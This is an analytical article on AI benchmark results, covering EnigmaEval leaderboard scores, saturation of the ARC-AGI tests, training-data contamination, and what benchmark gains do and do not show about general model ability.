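Scale Labs' *EnigmaEval* leaderboard now combines the hard puzzles with the rest, so its scores, including the top five, are not directly comparable with scores on either set alone. About a fifth of the puzzles are hard, which puts o1's combined score at about 5.6%.

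| Model | Combined accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, high effort | 39.3 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 37.1 ± 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high effort | 36.8 ± 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high effort | 25.4 ± 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high effort | 23.5 ± 2.4 |

The ranges for the first three models overlap, so their order is uncertain. Claude Fable 5 solved about seven times o1's share of all the puzzles. Epoch reports that models still score near zero on the hard set. If that is true of Claude Fable 5, it solved about 49% of the normal puzzles, compared with 7% for o1.

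These scores can't show how much of the improvement came from better vision. Scale Labs has two versions of each puzzle, the original pages and a human transcription that keeps the pictures but makes the text easy to extract. Comparing a model's scores on the two versions would help separate trouble reading documents from trouble reasoning, but the published ranking has only one score per model.

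Models may also have seen the puzzles and their solutions in training, because both came from public archives. Scale Labs tested most of the models after the benchmark's release and marks those results with a warning. In July 2026 it published the whole dataset, which makes the test easier to reproduce but also easier to train on.

### Why benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are saturated, and so is ARC-AGI-3 for models running with the provider adapter. Developers may have trained their models for such tests, or the models may have become more capable in general.

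Keeping a test's puzzles hidden prevents models from memorizing the answers, but models can still train on similar puzzles, and there are signs that they have. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, reports that models matched the digits in the grids to the correct colors without being told which digit meant which color. They had presumably learned the code from published ARC puzzles.

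Training on one kind of puzzle can raise a model's score without giving it any general ability. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half, only on ARC puzzles. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The 2025 release of o3, which could also write programs and solve contest mathematics, scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The two ARC-AGI-2 scores may come from different sets of puzzles, but they still show that a higher score need not mean a more capable model.

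The near-zero scores on each new version are weaker evidence than many assume that success on the old one was narrow. ARC Prize designs each version to be hard for current models, so low initial scores partly reflect how it selects tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, the standard setup lowered scores further. Scores can therefore understate a model's ability, as well as overstate it after practice.

The best evidence for general ability comes from outside these tests. Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody could have trained a model on the answer to an unsolved problem. ARC Prize's organizers argue that such work draws on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

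But mathematics is also the field in which reinforcement learning works best. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, called the model impressive but expected it to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Mowshowitz similarly complained that GPT-6.2 Astra solved extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted. Most of the reactions Mowshowitz collected were negative, although the model had just scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

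Models also rank differently on different tests, which a single general ability can't explain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on Epoch's index, 157.7 to 154.6, but it solved 23.5% of EnigmaEval's puzzles while Gemini solved 36.8%. A model's strengths still depend on what its developer trained it to do.

The combined evidence supports a real and fairly broad improvement, but any single saturated test is likely to exaggerate it. Practice on ARC puzzles can't teach a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and such a proof wouldn't show how well the model follows an ambiguous request or reads a clock.

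ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Models released before then will not have been trained on its puzzles, so their scores should be less inflated than those of later models. Their scores could be too low, though, if ARC Prize chooses tasks that these models fail.
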